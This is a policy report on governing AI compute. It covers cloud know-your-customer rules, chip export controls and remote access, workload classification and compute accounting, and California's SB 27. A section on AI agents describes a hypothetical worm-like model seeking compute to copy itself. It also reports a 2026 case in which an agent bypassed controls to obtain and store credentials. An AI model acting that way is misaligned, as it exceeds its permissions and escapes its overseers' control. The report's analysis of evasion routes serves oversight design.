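The proposal is based on two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require providers to verify and record the identity of foreign account holders, in order to combat malicious cyber activity. In October 2023, President Biden added the reports on large training runs and the checks by foreign resellers in Executive Order 14110. The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 didn't affect the 2021 order.

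The rule therefore lost only part of its basis. The department could still require American providers to identify foreign customers and could impose special measures. To require the training reports, it would need either a new order or an argument that the reports serve the purpose of the old one. It could conceivably make that argument, because the proposal defines the models in question by their potential use in cyberattacks. The argument would be harder to make for models that are dangerous in some other way.

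The U.S. Department of Commerce had not issued a final rule by March 2025, and the rule appears to remain a proposal nearly three years after publication. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed his call for mandatory screening in December 2026, which he probably would not have done if the rule had taken effect. American providers have their own reasons to identify customers, such as billing, but no general duty to do so.

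### Customer checks in the sale of chips to China

One US rule in force mentions KYC procedures, but it concerns the buyers of American chips. In January 2026, BIS began deciding case by case on licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau, instead of presuming it would deny them (Federal Register, 2026). The policy covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, with total processing performance (TPP, the measure of a chip's power in US export rules) below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit.

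A Chinese buyer may itself be a cloud provider, so BIS set conditions on who may use the chips remotely. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "rigorous" KYC procedures at the receiving company, but on those procedures the binding text only requires the exporter to obtain a description and submit it to BIS. The exporter must also confirm that no military or otherwise prohibited user will get remote access, and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

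The rule thus relies on a Chinese company to check its customers and on an American exporter to vouch for the result. BIS intends to confirm the certifications routinely, by any method it considers appropriate. It can refuse the exporter's next licence if they prove false, but it can't switch off chips that have already arrived. The conditions may discourage a large Chinese cloud that wants further shipments. They give much less protection against a buyer that has all the chips it needs. (The rule of November 2026 on remote access deals with Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere.)

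### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) asks governments to expand customer checks according to risk. Providers would identify who is obtaining frontier-scale compute and who ultimately controls it. They would also keep watching for signs that someone had taken over the account, was evading the rules or was seriously misusing the service. Microsoft wants similar checks on customers who get special access to high-risk capabilities of finished models. Neither Egan and Heim's scheme nor the Commerce Department's rule covers those customers.

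Microsoft's five steps for federal lawmakers include requiring cloud providers to know their customers, according to Giella (2026) in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. Constantin reports that Smith wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation in the first half of 2027. The legislation's prospects are poor because the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto it, according to press reports summarised in KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*.

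KBY Technologies adds that Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and would extend them to intermediaries. Microsoft says it already screens customers in proportion to risk on Foundry, its platform for AI models, and that large providers should share their tools with small ones. It also wants governments to agree on a common minimum for verifying customers and owners, keeping records and sharing information, so that malicious customers can't exploit the country with the weakest rules.

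The plan is closer to Egan and Heim's than to the Commerce Department's, because it focuses on the largest amounts of compute and its summary doesn't distinguish foreign customers from American ones. Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing. Customer checks would then be among the few remaining controls on people who run these models in the cloud.

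### Privacy, cost and competition

In practice, providers would have to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, even an American renting one small server would have to satisfy the provider that they were American. Providers would also keep foreign customers' addresses, payment details and login times for years. The department would require safeguards such as encryption and would limit access to employees who needed the records. The records would still attract thieves, and one stated purpose of the rule is to make it easier for law enforcement to request them.

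The privacy objection is much weaker against Egan and Heim's scheme. A company spending tens of millions of dollars on compute has usually given the same information to its bank. Its provider wouldn't have to read its code or data, since the scheme relies on identity, chip-hours and the type of cluster ordered. Egan and Heim set this limit to avoid a dispute like the one between Apple and the FBI in 2016. As a result, the provider can record what a customer says it will do with the compute but often can't confirm it.

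The cost to small providers also depends mainly on the threshold. Banks' compliance with financial-crime rules cost an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022, and similar checks for every rented server could also be expensive. If a check cost $20, it would use up four months' revenue from a customer who pays $5 a month, but it would be negligible in a $43 million rental. The department would let providers fit their programmes to their size, and it envisaged a consortium to help smaller firms detect abuse. A small hosting company would still need a written programme and an annual certification, but a compute threshold would exempt it from both.

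Customers who dislike the checks might move to foreign clouds, and the proposed rule would do little to prevent this. A foreign company renting out its own machines abroad would have no duties under the rule, even if all its chips came from Nvidia. Egan and Heim recommended seeking agreement with allies first and threatening to withhold chips only as a last resort.

How serious this problem is depends on what the customer needs. A hacker can rent an adequate server almost anywhere, but a developer that needs 10,000 connected H100s for ninety days has far fewer suppliers, and most of the world's AI compute belongs to five American companies. The objection is therefore stronger against the original purpose of the Commerce Department's rule, stopping cyberattacks, than against checks on frontier-scale compute.

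The competitive advantage to incumbents is harder to remove. KBY Technologies expects people to read Microsoft's plan as both a safety argument and a competitive one, since Microsoft sells frontier AI itself. If Microsoft already screens its customers, a legal duty would mostly add costs for its smaller rivals. Sharing tools would reduce those costs, but the rivals would then depend on a competitor to meet a legal requirement. A government agency or an independent body could supply the tools instead.

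Sharing customer information raises a related problem, because a large provider could learn which developers are growing and where they rent. Egan and Heim suggest *private set intersection*, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two providers could discover that a customer had split an order between them and learn nothing about each other's other customers. This works only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers, or at least a detail they can match, such as a bank account.

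### A shell company

Suppose a fictional company, Alder Compute, was formed in Delaware six months ago and wants to rent 10,000 H100s. Five holding companies each own 20% of it, and a hired director signs the contract. One foreign investor secretly controls all five holding companies on behalf of a laboratory that can't legally buy the chips.

On paper, no owner reaches 25%, but the investor controls 100%. The provider would have to trace every holding company to find that out. If it concluded that Alder and its owners were all US persons, the 2024 proposal's identification duties would end there. A well-disguised foreign laboratory might therefore face only the "reasonable due diligence" that the proposal requires for customers who claim to be American, while an honest foreign start-up would face a full examination.

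Egan and Heim expected help from a federal register of beneficial owners, which was due to open in January 2024. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so Alder wouldn't have to appear in the register.

A customer can hide its ownership more easily than the source of its money. A six-month-old company with no products has to explain where it got $43 million, and Egan and Heim would let the provider withdraw access if it couldn't. Logins from the laboratory's country, or large data transfers to it, would be further evidence. So few customers place orders of this size that the government could investigate the doubtful ones itself. It couldn't do that for every foreign customer of every hosting company, which is a strong argument for a high threshold.

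The investor could instead set up ten shells and rent 1,000 chips through each. Over ninety days each shell would use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of a threshold of 10²⁵. Training one model across ten separate clusters is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast connections, but the clusters could easily run copies of a finished model. Structuring is therefore a bigger problem for checks on inference than for checks on training.

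### A reseller's customer

Now suppose an American provider sells capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 10,000 H100s to the start-up. The provider's contract and invoices name only the reseller.

Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the reseller would identify the start-up and its owners. If the start-up planned a reportable training run, the reseller would have 15 days to tell the American provider, which would have to inform the department within 30 days of the transaction. The proposal is weakest in relying on the reseller's judgement, because the reseller would lose a $43 million sale if it rejected the customer. The American provider also has an incentive not to look too closely at a reseller that brings in so much business. The department could penalise the American provider but would find it harder to penalise a small company in Singapore.

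If the Singapore company sold the capacity to a second reseller, which then rented it to the start-up, the American provider would have no contract with the company that dealt with the user. The proposal's definition of a foreign reseller is probably broad enough to include the second reseller, so the provider would be responsible for checks carried out by a business it might never have heard of. The provider could prevent this by banning further resale in its contracts, or by requiring the final user's name for any order above a certain size.

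Checking every company in the chain would mostly duplicate work. When Microsoft rents machines from a specialised cloud provider and lets a developer use them, Microsoft is in the best position to identify the developer. The provider that owns the machines only needs to know that Microsoft is reselling them and has accepted the duty to identify customers. This is sensible for a large, well-supervised reseller but risky for a new one. Cutting off a bad reseller also cuts off its honest customers, so a provider would need a way to transfer them to another supplier within the 30 days.

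### An account opened by an AI agent

An AI agent could open a cloud account, because it can fill in forms, supply documents and pay by card. The 2024 proposal defines a customer as an individual or an entity, and an entity as some form of organisation, so an AI agent doesn't qualify as a customer. If a company has authorised the agent to rent servers, the company is the customer. The provider should then verify the company's identity and, although the proposal doesn't mention this, the agent's authority to act for the company.

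An agent that acts for nobody is the more dangerous case. In a 2023 footnote, Egan and Heim imagined a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. They wanted providers to make sure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. An agent with stolen identity papers might still pass this check, particularly if the provider verifies customers without documents or human contact.

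An agent could also avoid the checks made when an account is opened by using a stolen key to an existing account. The verified customer would then be a real company that knew nothing about it. According to reports cited by KBY Technologies, Microsoft's white paper describes a 2026 case in which one of the company's own agents bypassed controls to obtain and store credentials. Only continuing checks could catch such an intruder, for example by detecting that a retailer's account had suddenly started renting AI chips.

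Microsoft proposes that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions it needs for its task. A provider could then refuse to rent servers to an agent without a named owner. This would help with agents whose operators follow the rules, but a runaway agent could pretend to be a human customer, and the provider would then have to rely on checking identity papers.

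An agent of this kind would also need very little compute. Eight H100s running for thirty days at 40% of peak speed perform about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,200 of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so a scheme designed for frontier training would not detect the agent. To catch it, providers would have to identify everyone who rents even a few AI chips, which would reduce privacy and burden small firms in ways that a high threshold avoids. Egan and Heim suggested a compromise, with light identity checks for all infrastructure customers and a full investigation only for the largest. The light checks would have to distinguish a person from an agent with a stolen passport.

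## What a cloud provider can tell about an AI workload

Even a perfect identity check does not show what a customer does with the chips. The start-up with 10,000 H100s could be training one large model, training twenty small ones or answering questions for a million users. Each of these jobs is a *workload*. *Workload classification* means identifying what kind of job is running, and *compute accounting* means estimating how many operations a job or a customer has used. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can do both for large jobs, mostly with data they already have.

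Classification and accounting use the number of machines running, how hard they are working and how much data passes between them, so the provider doesn't need to read the customer's data. This is roughly like having a phone bill rather than a recording of the calls. A provider can't find out from the machines alone which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. If it opened the start-up's files, it could see the training program, the text fed into the model and the weights. Under their terms of service, providers don't open customers' files without permission unless that is necessary to keep the cluster working or required by law.

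Compute accounting is useful even when classification fails. If a customer has used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, none of their jobs can have used more than that.

### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into four stages: design, when researchers try out small versions; training; enhancement, or further training on a smaller dataset; and deployment, when people use the model. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a provider can rule out nearly all its customers before looking at anything in detail. Several ordinary records then help it tell whether the few that remain are training or running inference.

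| Record | Large training run | Serving users | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bill: type and number of chips, hours of use | Thousands of top-end chips on one fast network, for weeks or months | Any number of chips, often in several places, rising and falling with demand | Hardly at all |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular patterns | Lighter, mostly within small groups of machines | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
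| Traffic with the internet | Little while the run lasts | A constant stream of requests and replies | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Power draw | High and fairly steady | Higher by day than by night | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Activity inside the chips | Arithmetic units busy nearly all the time | Memory often busier than the arithmetic units | Partly, at a similar cost |

The bill is the best evidence, because a customer who wants 30,000 chips has to order and pay for them, but it only shows what the customer could have done with them. Other records, such as power use, narrow this down, though each has innocent explanations. Steady power use across thousands of chips can come from a weather simulation, or from a company running a finished model over its entire document archive, which can continue all night because no users are waiting for replies.

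Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often already collect such data to tune their services. Tools for measuring activity inside the chips exist, but only some providers use them.

The procedure they suggest starts with a list of the hardware arrangements that could be used to train a frontier model. The provider gathers records from known jobs on each arrangement and uses them to set limits or to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. It then asks customers on that hardware to declare their workloads, compares the declarations with the records and follows up on doubtful cases. The classifier adds little if the start-up declares a training run, but it is useful when a customer claims to be serving users and its cluster has exchanged almost nothing with the internet for six weeks.

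### How accurate classification is

The main accuracy figure that Heim and colleagues cite is 95%, from Weiss and colleagues (2022), whose classifiers identified which of ten neural network architectures a job was using. Weiss and colleagues used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains chip-level records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Other researchers have reached similar accuracy on other kinds of supercomputer job, in some cases from power draw alone.

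These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a provider could identify a frontier training run 95% of the time. Telling ten architectures apart is a different task from telling training from inference. The researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. A customer with something to hide would also try to disguise its job, and Heim and colleagues expect this incentive to grow as frontier models become more valuable.

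An error rate of 5% is also high when reportable training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 sizeable jobs, ten of which are reportable training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions would find nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about fifty of the other 990 jobs, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. The provider could lose innocent customers by reporting them to a regulator. If it first uses billing records to rule out customers without enough chips, and forty jobs remain, including the ten training runs, the same classifier would produce only one or two false alarms, which staff could resolve with a phone call. Billing records can therefore rule out most of the jobs that aren't reportable, and the classifier is better suited to choosing which of the remaining customers to question than to deciding whom to report.

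### Counting the operations

The compute used in a training run follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the software achieves. With H100s (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) at 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A developer with 30,000 H100s would need about 2,300 hours, or just under fourteen weeks. At $2 per chip-hour it would pay about $139 million. (Heim and colleagues suggest around 60,000 H100s for ninety days at 34% utilisation, but by this formula such a run would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 chips would be enough.)

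The provider knows exactly how many chips were used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, but utilisation is less certain. At 30% utilisation the run would take 93 million chip-hours, and at 50% it would take 56 million.

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with this. For a *theoretical* estimate, the provider calculates the compute from the bill and an assumed utilisation. Assuming 100% gives the most compute the customer could have used. With 16-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs at least about 28 million chip-hours, so the start-up's 21.6 million would not be enough. But H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a start-up that trained entirely in 8-bit could cross the threshold at 64% utilisation. That would be exceptionally efficient, but the provider can't rule it out from the bill.

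An *empirical* estimate uses measurements. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and a provider with access to those counters doesn't need to assume a utilisation rate. Without them, it can estimate compute from the traffic to and from the chips' memory, or more roughly from power use, which doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count gives only an upper limit on the compute that went into any one model, because it includes work that the developer repeated after a crash or threw away.

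The developer can calculate the total another way. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The provider doesn't know the number of weights or tokens, so the developer's calculation is a useful check on the provider's estimate. A regulator can ask the developer for it and compare the two figures, and a threefold difference would need an explanation.

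### A run divided among several providers

The calculation is harder when no single provider supplies all the chip-hours. A developer could move a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from one provider to the next, or use several clusters at the same time.

| Arrangement | H100s at each provider | Days at each provider | FLOP each provider counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One provider | 30,000 | 96 | 10²⁶ |
| Three providers in turn | 30,000 | 32 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
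| Three providers at once | 10,000 | 96 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

Measuring the rate of computing exposes a customer who uses the providers in turn, but not one who uses them all at once. A customer with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and it looks much like the start-up to each provider.

The remaining clue is traffic, because three clusters training one model have to keep exchanging updates. Each would send and receive far more data than a cluster does in an ordinary training run. Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and some bill for it. The long-distance links also slow the training down, which makes this arrangement expensive today. A training method that needed less communication would make the arrangement harder to detect and less expensive.

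Pooled reporting would let a regulator add up the chip-hours. Three reports for the same customer over the same 96 days would total 69 million chip-hours, and the regulator would know that a run above the threshold was possible. Providers would have to report customers well below the threshold, because if they reported only those above 10²⁶ FLOP, none of the three would report anything. A floor of 10²⁵ FLOP would require all three to report. At 40% utilisation, that floor corresponds to about $14 million of rented H100s, so it would still exclude almost every customer.

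Providers would also need a common unit for measuring different chips, and customer checks that can show when three account holders are the same company. The pooled total would have to include the developer's own chips and any clusters abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around controls based on hardware location.

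A pooled total is still only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Three separate models of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP add up to about the same total as one model of 10²⁶ FLOP. To distinguish the two cases, the regulator would have to look at the traffic between the clusters or ask the developer, who could show three sets of training logs if the models were separate.

### What thresholds leave out

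The revoked US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold for hardware as well as for training runs. It required owners of clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and a fast internal network to report the clusters' existence and location. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. The 30,000 chips in the worked example have less than a third of it, yet they can complete a reportable run in fourteen weeks. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware threshold would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training. To cover every cluster able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

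Lawmakers have since begun to combine FLOP thresholds with financial ones. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, has a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A financial test makes it harder for a rich developer to escape the rules by training with less compute, but it exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model.

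Thresholds also need revision, and the bills differ on whether to raise or lower them. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). That would spare companies that pose little risk as large runs become common. But cheaper training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, and the summary mentions no power to do so. California's AB 1, introduced in December 2026, would lower the threshold in the state's existing AI transparency law to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *RTFB*, a reading of two new California bills (Mowshowitz, 2026).

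Heim and colleagues would use other indicators alongside compute, such as the type of training data, how widely a model is used, whether it can access the internet and how far it can act without supervision. A cloud provider can estimate the scale of use, but it relies on the developer for the other information.

### When training and inference overlap

The distinction between training and inference was clearer when developers used nearly all their training compute on one long run over a huge body of text. Many now use much of it for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference and adjusting the weights is training, so the provider's records show a mixture. It isn't obvious how much of this a FLOP threshold should count, and a provider that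 measures only the total can't separate the parts. The same problem arises when a developer uses a finished model to write training material for the next one.

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. When they do, the FLOP used in training understate what the model can do. A provider can see heavy inference but can't tell whether the model is answering customers or doing AI research for the developer.

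Confidential computing hides data and code from the owner of the machine, and it may also prevent the provider from seeing measurements from inside the chips. The provider still knows how many chips the customer has, how long the customer has them and how much power they draw.

Most of these cases are difficult because two jobs with the same pattern of activity can have different purposes, and better sensors won't solve that. Only the developer knows the purpose, so proposals from late 2026 start with the developer's own records and add an outside check.

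### Dean and Larsen's scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies show how they divide their compute between making models more capable and everything else. The four-step scheme is meant to make it possible to verify a slowdown in which a company keeps all its chips but uses fewer of them to develop stronger AI.

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user who started it. For research jobs, the log includes the code and data sets. For inference it includes the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training and, unless the user's data is exempt from storage, the text itself.
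2. The company converts all chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Idle chips have their own category.
3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
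4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

In the example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to customer conversations that later help train models. Serving other customers takes 19%, classifiers that check for misuse and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. In the example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

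A developer could cheat by labelling capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each report describe a sample of, say, thirty supposedly harmless projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the chance that at least one of the thirty draws would hit it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 26%. Even if a mislabelled project is drawn, a reader has to recognise it from a description written by the company.

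Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% despite those incentives. That estimate covers only the kinds of cheating they considered, so an unforeseen trick could make the error larger.

OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 6% error refers to a company's total compute, it would amount to about 100,000 of these, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks at 40% utilisation. The scheme could show that a company had cut capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute, but it couldn't rule out a hidden training run of that size.

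Dean and Larsen worry most about two ways of cheating that don't require an outright lie: using compute that isn't recorded in the company's log, and putting capabilities work in the wrong category. Cloud providers can help with the first. An auditor could add up the invoices from Amazon, Google and other providers and compare them with the chip-hours in the log. If the company owns its data centres, the auditor would need purchase records and power bills instead. Providers can do little about miscategorised work, because the machines behave the same whatever label the company gives the job.

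### The California bill

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

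The bill would also let the state act on the figures. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms that would take effect on 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of compute that a developer may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The other would make a developer wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

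The two mechanisms would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said this meant the five fastest-moving laboratories, but did not name them. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and could require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

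An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster, including cloud providers, to write and follow procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 27 makes the developer report instead, which suits its purpose better because a provider can't reliably tell research from customer service. But the evaluators would need evidence from someone other than the developer, and requiring providers to confirm each developer's total chip-hours would supply some.

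A weakness of capping research at a share of a company's compute is that the company can raise the limit by adding more chips. Suppose a company has 1 million H100s and uses 660,000 of them for research. A 20% cap would cut that to 200,000, but the company could use 660,000 again if it expanded to 3.3 million H100s. The cap would still slow it down for a while, because it would have to pay for the other 2.6 million and find a use for them. A laboratory with few customers would find the cap much harder to meet than one with a popular chatbot. If idle chips count towards the total, a company could also comply by buying old chips and leaving them switched off.

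Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, worries about caps on a fraction of compute but supports other provisions. Mowshowitz says the bill could also lead to absolute limits on advances in capabilities, which a company couldn't loosen by buying more chips. In a later post, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses several yardsticks for models, including perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Perplexity would reflect progress from better algorithms, which a count of chip-hours misses.

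The start date looks ambitious. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. California bills usually take effect the following January, and Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a faster start normally requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another special route. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it. The cost of the independent evaluations is still undecided.

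### Confidentiality

The records of a computing cluster can reveal a good deal about its user. A rival who knew the number of chips and the start of a run could estimate how large a developer's next model will be and when it will be ready. Measurements from inside the chips are even more sensitive, and Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some of them could expose details of the customer's data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is sharpest when basic facts such as location or computing capacity reveal strategically sensitive information.

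The objection applies more strongly to Dean and Larsen's scheme. Its log would link code, data sets, users and conversations, so anyone who stole it would have a guide to the company's research. The scheme makes an exception for users whose data the company doesn't store, which protects those users but leaves the auditor with no text to check for that part of the inference. The published percentages would reveal much less, though competitors could still see when a company was moving chips from customers to research.

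Some designs limit how much information anyone has to disclose. The UN board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that send their readings to an outside party. These reveal very little, but they can't show what the chips are computing, so they don't resolve the difficulty with reinforcement learning. Confidential computing can go further by letting a developer and an evaluator agree on a program that both can inspect, run it on the developer's model and the evaluator's secret test, and learn only the result. The board doubts that current versions would withstand every attack by a state. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that such methods still needed testing in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on checking training runs than on checking finished models.

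Future chips might be able to prove any property of a computation without revealing the rest. The UN board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to impossibility. The board is concerned with rival states that have no inspector they both trust. A government regulating companies on its own territory can use simpler means, such as giving an auditor access to the log on the developer's premises, forbidding copies and punishing leaks. The cloud provider then only has to report chip-hours, dates and the customer's name, all of which it needs for the invoice anyway.

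## Remote access to chips as an export

A Chinese developer can use an American chip without taking delivery of it. Suppose the start-up with 10,000 H100s has its head office in Shanghai and rents the chips in a Malaysian data centre. Sending those chips to Shanghai has required a US licence since October 2022. Renting them in Malaysia didn't require one until November 2026, because US export law didn't treat a rental as an export.

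### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, control the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. A company exports something when it ships a server to another country or lets someone abroad download a program. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) how cloud computing came to fall outside these rules. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network wasn't subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Similarly, it reasoned that no export took place when a foreign customer used a program on an American server but couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

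Excluding remote access from export controls makes sense if the concern is the chip itself, because a tenant can't resell a rented chip, take it apart or keep it after the contract ends. But developers rent chips to produce model weights, and a start-up in Shanghai that trains a model on chips abroad can download the weights and use them as if it had trained the model at home. Export controls meant to stop China from training advanced models will therefore have a gap if they cover only the physical chips.

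The opinions also meant that the law treated owners and tenants very differently. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located. The start-up couldn't buy chips for its own building in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company next door. When BIS published the guidance in May 2026, genuine data-centre operators who had followed the regulations didn't have to stop using the chips they had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

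### Renting and smuggling through third countries

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, shows how large the rental business became. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so it is debatable how independent Megaspeed was from Alibaba.

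Besides Megaspeed, giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system itself, and for good reasons.

The other route through third countries is smuggling, which from the outside can look like remote access. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of them. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

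SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, compared with about 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Part of the firm's evidence is public trade statistics, set out in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Some of the servers that take such routes are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and only AI servers cost that much.

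Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. By comparison, Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing their sale there in December 2025, less than a third of the number Megaspeed imported.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips to third countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and its closest partners, the third contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the second contained all other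 countries.

According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each second-tier country would have had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double by making certain commitments to the US government. An exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The rule also let approved data-centre operators import more if they met security conditions.

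Quotas would have restricted rentals indirectly, since a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. Megaspeed alone imported well over twice as many chips as the basic quota for a whole country. But the quotas would also have limited countries such as India and Poland, whose companies had no connection with China. Industry and allied governments protested.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). In May, BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

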